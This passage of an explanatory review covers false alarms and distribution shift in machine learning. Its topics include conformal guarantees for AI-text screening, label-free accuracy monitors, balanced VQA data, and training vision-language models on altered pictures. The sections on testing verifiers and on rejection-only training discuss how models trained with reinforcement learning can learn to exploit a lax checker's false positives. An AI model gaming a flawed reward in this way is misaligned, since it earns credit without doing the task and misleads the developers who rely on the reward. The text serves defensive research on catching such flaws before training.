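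In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) treat each combination of a class and another attribute, such as an object and its background, as a separate label. They then use expectation-maximisation to estimate each combination's share of the new data. The method needs training data labelled with the attribute, and the estimates can be hard to compute when there are many combinations.

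In the earlier example of an animal and a grassy background, the old rule has an FPR of 60% and a miss rate of 5% when 60% of the pictures without the animal have grass. With the right shares, such a correction could produce the most accurate rule, which reports the animal only when both the grass and the real feature are present. This rule lowers the FPR to 12% but raises the miss rate to 24%.

### Guarantees on false alarms

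Conformal calibration sets a limit on false alarms without assuming that scores follow any particular curve. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, apply it to software that screens documents for AI-written text. The software first scores *m* documents by human writers. If *k* of them score at least as high as a new document, the new document gets the value

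*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*m* + 1).

The software raises an alert if *p* is at or below a chosen limit α, such as 1%. With 99 calibration documents and a limit of 1%, it raises an alert only if a new document scores higher than all of them. If the new document is also by a human writer from the same population as the calibration documents, each of the 100 documents is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alert is at most 1%.

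The limit can fail when the new writers come from a different population. Mandap and colleagues show that the chance of a false alert is then at most

α + total variation distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any one event. A distance of 0.05 can therefore raise a promised false positive rate of 1% to as much as 6%, if the shift moves an extra 5% of human documents into the range that triggers alerts. Lowering the promised rate to 0.1% would reduce the upper bound only to 5.1%.

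The true rate can also be well below the bound. In the earlier example, where one group of writers' essays score one standard deviation above the rest, the total variation distance is 0.38. With a 5% limit, the bound is therefore 43%, but the group's actual FPR is 26%. A school would not know the distance and could not establish it from a small sample of new essays without further assumptions.

Even without a shift, the promised 1% is an average over all the calibration samples a school might have drawn. With 99 documents, about one sample in seven would give an FPR above 2%. The 1% is also an average across all writers. As Mandap and colleagues point out, a guarantee for non-native writers would need enough calibration documents from that group. The school would also have to know who belongs to it.

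Checking a document repeatedly also raises the false positive rate. Twelve independent checks, each with a 1% limit, would flag about 11% of human documents. Mandap and colleagues offer two solutions. One divides the 1% among the checks, which takes at least 1,199 calibration documents if the shares are equal. The other compares the document's highest score across the checks with the highest score each calibration document reaches over the full planned sequence, and needs only 99 calibration documents.

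The paper contains proofs but no trial on real text, so it gives no detection rates. The guarantee does not limit how often a detector misses AI-written text. A detector that gave every document the same score would satisfy it but detect none. Mandap and colleagues therefore treat the absence of an alert as insufficient evidence, not as proof that a human wrote the document.

### Monitoring accuracy without labels

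Users who cannot prevent a shift from causing errors may still be able to detect the damage. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin.

The filter uses twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability and how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. A simple model, trained on labelled data from the original source, uses these signals to predict whether each answer is right. The filter then compares the average prediction on the original test data with the average on the new data. The default assumption is that accuracy has fallen too far, and the filter labels the classifier "suitable" only if the evidence against that is strong enough. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive".

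Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests on a dataset of satellite images that varied by year and region, with the margin set to zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the new data, and the filter never rated the classifier suitable. It made occasional mistakes when the drop was smaller. It also often returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by up to 3 points.

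The guarantee holds only if the predictions of correctness are well calibrated on the new data, which nobody can verify without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and adjusting the margin by the error it reveals. Their method does not cover label shift, and it monitors only accuracy, which can hide a surge in false alarms. When positives became rare, the hospital classifier became slightly more accurate, but most of its alerts were false. A filter would have missed this problem even with a perfect estimate of accuracy.

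A simpler monitor estimates a model's error rate by subtracting its average confidence from 100%, so an average confidence of 99% implies an error rate of 1%. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this monitor in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, using detectors that distinguish ships, buoys and a simulated target from the radar echoes of waves. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on 70 others made at different hours and in different sea conditions.

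Error rates estimated from the detectors' average confidence were too low, most severely where the detectors did worst. On the two-class task, these estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points, with low-error and high-error recordings weighted equally. Estimates from two new methods were off by 3.8 and 2.2 points. With five classes, the average-confidence estimates were off by 38 points, and those from the new methods by 9.5 and 6.2 points.

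The new methods use the class proportions of the training data. Suppose half of 100 radar readings contain a target, but the detector reports a target in 80 of them and gives every answer 99% confidence. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 1%, but at least 30 of the 80 reports must be false. The first new method matches the detector's outputs to 50 "target" labels and 50 "no target" labels with as little total mismatch as possible, and the average remaining mismatch gives an estimated error rate of about 30%. The second method counts the poor matches instead of averaging the mismatch, which reduces the influence of extreme outputs.

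The method works only if the class proportions stay about the same, as Zang and colleagues assume. If 80 of the readings contained targets, it would estimate an error rate of 30% even for a detector that was right every time. False alarms and misses can also cancel out in the estimate. A detector that reported 20 false targets and missed 20 real ones would have an error rate of 40%, but its reports would match the expected proportions, so the estimate would be 1%.

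### Assuming the wrong kind of shift

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimators that make opposite assumptions about a shift. The model being tested predicts which subscribers to a music service will not renew. In one scenario, users became less active and so more likely to leave. In another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for half the users, whose behaviour had not changed. Recorded activity fell in both scenarios.

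The first estimator assumes that users with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before, so it gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones. The second assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it reuses the past outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 runs.

| What happened | Assume no change | Reweight past users | Carry over past outcomes |
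|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline recorded activity as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate when its assumption held but worse than no correction when it did not. Reweighting failed after the pipeline fault because it treated active users whose activity was recorded as zero like past users who had really stopped listening. When both changes occurred, making no correction worked best of the three options.

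Leest and colleagues propose using pipeline records, such as a marker of a failed lookup, to reproduce a fault in old labelled data. They then reweight those data using only the features that the fault did not affect. In tests with simulated faults, separating the fault's effects from other changes in the data generally improved the estimates. The main tests assumed that engineers had identified the fault, so an unnoticed fault could still distort the estimates.

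### Balancing the training data

Developers who control the training data can try to remove the pattern that causes one-sided errors. Goyal and colleagues did this for visual question answering in a second version of the VQA dataset. For each question and picture, they showed a worker 24 similar pictures and asked for one where the same question made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for the original and the chosen picture, so it must get at least one wrong.

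The table gives the accuracy of the 2016 challenge winner on yes/no questions.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 81.2% |
| Original | Balanced | 70.4% |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 74.9% |
| Balanced, about twice the size | Balanced | 77.4% |

Balancing recovered part of the lost accuracy, though some of that gain came from having more data. Goyal and colleagues also counted picture pairs for another system. Retraining raised the share of pairs with two right answers only from 13.5% to 17.7%. The share with the same answer for both pictures fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, so the retrained system still failed to distinguish the pictures in about half the pairs. The results do not separate false positives from misses, so they don't show whether wrong "yes" answers fell while wrong "no" answers rose.

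Balancing is hardest for questions whose answers follow the strongest patterns. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable second picture, such as one of a banana that wasn't yellow, so these questions kept their original bias. In about 9% of cases, the second picture had the same answer as the first.

### Synthetic exceptions

Computer-generated pictures can supply the exceptions that photographs lack. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) trained two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to count the legs of simple drawn birds and four-legged animals. One version of each model learned from worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) and another from rewards (reinforcement learning). The study then tested both versions on the altered pictures in VLMBias.

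| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

These figures are the shares of correct answers on altered animals. Even after training, the models got at least 65% of these animals wrong, and the gains on altered logos, flags and game boards were smaller and less consistent. Both models already counted the legs of ordinary animals almost perfectly, and training barely changed their accuracy on ordinary pictures, sometimes lowering it slightly. The training seems to have taught them something about animal legs more than a general habit of counting what is in the picture.

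In another of Alam's experiments, models saw finished board games and had to name the winner under either standard or reversed rules. Under the reversed rules, three in a row loses at noughts and crosses. Training on one set of rules improved results under those rules but reduced accuracy under the other set below the untrained model's. Training on both sets for two games improved results on two other games. Similarly, training only on five-legged animals could teach a model to answer "five" for a normal dog, so the training data need to include ordinary cases as well.

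Some of the gain is available without training. Alam turned the VLMBias pictures upside down and, in the questions put to 14 models, replaced the name of the thing to be counted with "ITEMs". Average accuracy on four counting tasks rose from 11.6% to 20.7%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 58.9%. Right answers replaced about half of the expected wrong answers that disappeared, and different wrong answers replaced the rest. Vo and colleagues found the same mixed effect when they removed the backgrounds of such pictures.

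### Testing verifiers before training

A verifier's false positives become more harmful once a model trains against them, so it is best to find them before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a method in which a program generates answers known to be right or wrong, including wrong answers of the kinds that carelessly written checkers tend to accept. The developer runs these answers through the verifier and a stricter one, then examines every answer that only the original verifier accepts.

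The paper first tested deliberately faulty verifiers, which accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong calls to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none. The most useful fixes were often simple. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the FPR from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. For programs, checking returned values instead of printed output cut the FPR from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

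The researcher introduced these faults deliberately, so the rates do not show how common such faults are. A test of existing open-source checkers is more informative. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematical answers and all 40 right ones. Another, based on the algebra package SymPy, accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. However, it could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. All 40 right answers were in formats it could read, but in training, a right answer in an unreadable format would count as wrong.

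A low FPR can also mean that a verifier isn't working. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not read any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so it could not show whether the checker would reject those too. Along with the FPR, reports on a verifier therefore need to give the share of answers it can read and the share of correct answers it rejects.

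Passing such a test is limited evidence of safety. Even if the 60 wrong answers were a random sample of what a model will produce, zero false positives would be compatible with a true FPR of up to about 5%. The sample is not random, because the test covers only faults that its designer thought of, and training can later produce answers unlike any of them.

### Learning only from rejections

If a verifier's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, training can use the rejections alone. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. They measured this difference in reliability before training two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

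| Verifier | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests on three sets of programming problems | 100% | 20% to 67% |
| Format and rule checks on logic puzzles | 100% | 73% to 78% |
| The model checking its own mathematics | 96% to 97% | 44% to 46% |

The method makes rejected answers less likely and gives accepted ones no direct reward. Lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, which may also be wrong. As a safeguard, the method weights each update by the share of the model's 16 answers to the question that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejects all 16, the question has no effect on training. The penalty on an answer also shrinks once the answer has become less likely than it was in the original model.

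Xu and colleagues compared learning only from rejections with GRPO, which rewards every accepted answer. They measured the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was right, averaged over five benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B the share was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after learning only from rejections. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%.

The advantage depends on how many attempts the model gets. The table shows the share of competitive programming problems from CodeContests that Qwen3-4B solved.

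| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Rejections only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

On a single attempt, GRPO did much better than rejection-only training, despite the false positives in its rewards. On another programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the model scored 25.3% on a single attempt after rejection-only training, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0%. A user who runs a model once would prefer GRPO on both benchmarks. The gains from rejection-only training at 16 or 512 attempts are useful only if something can pick out a right answer, and a verifier that accepts many wrong answers is poorly suited to that.

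The method also needs a verifier that catches enough errors. When the models checked their own mathematics, they flagged only 9% to 13% of their wrong answers, whereas public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs. Mathematics was the only benchmark where GRPO outperformed the method at 16 attempts, scoring 77.0% against 76.5% with Qwen3-8B.

Some verifiers have the opposite weakness. The rule-based mathematics checkers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues studied were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they also rejected many correct answers. Training only on the rejections would discard the acceptances, which were more reliable, and teach a model to avoid some correct answers.
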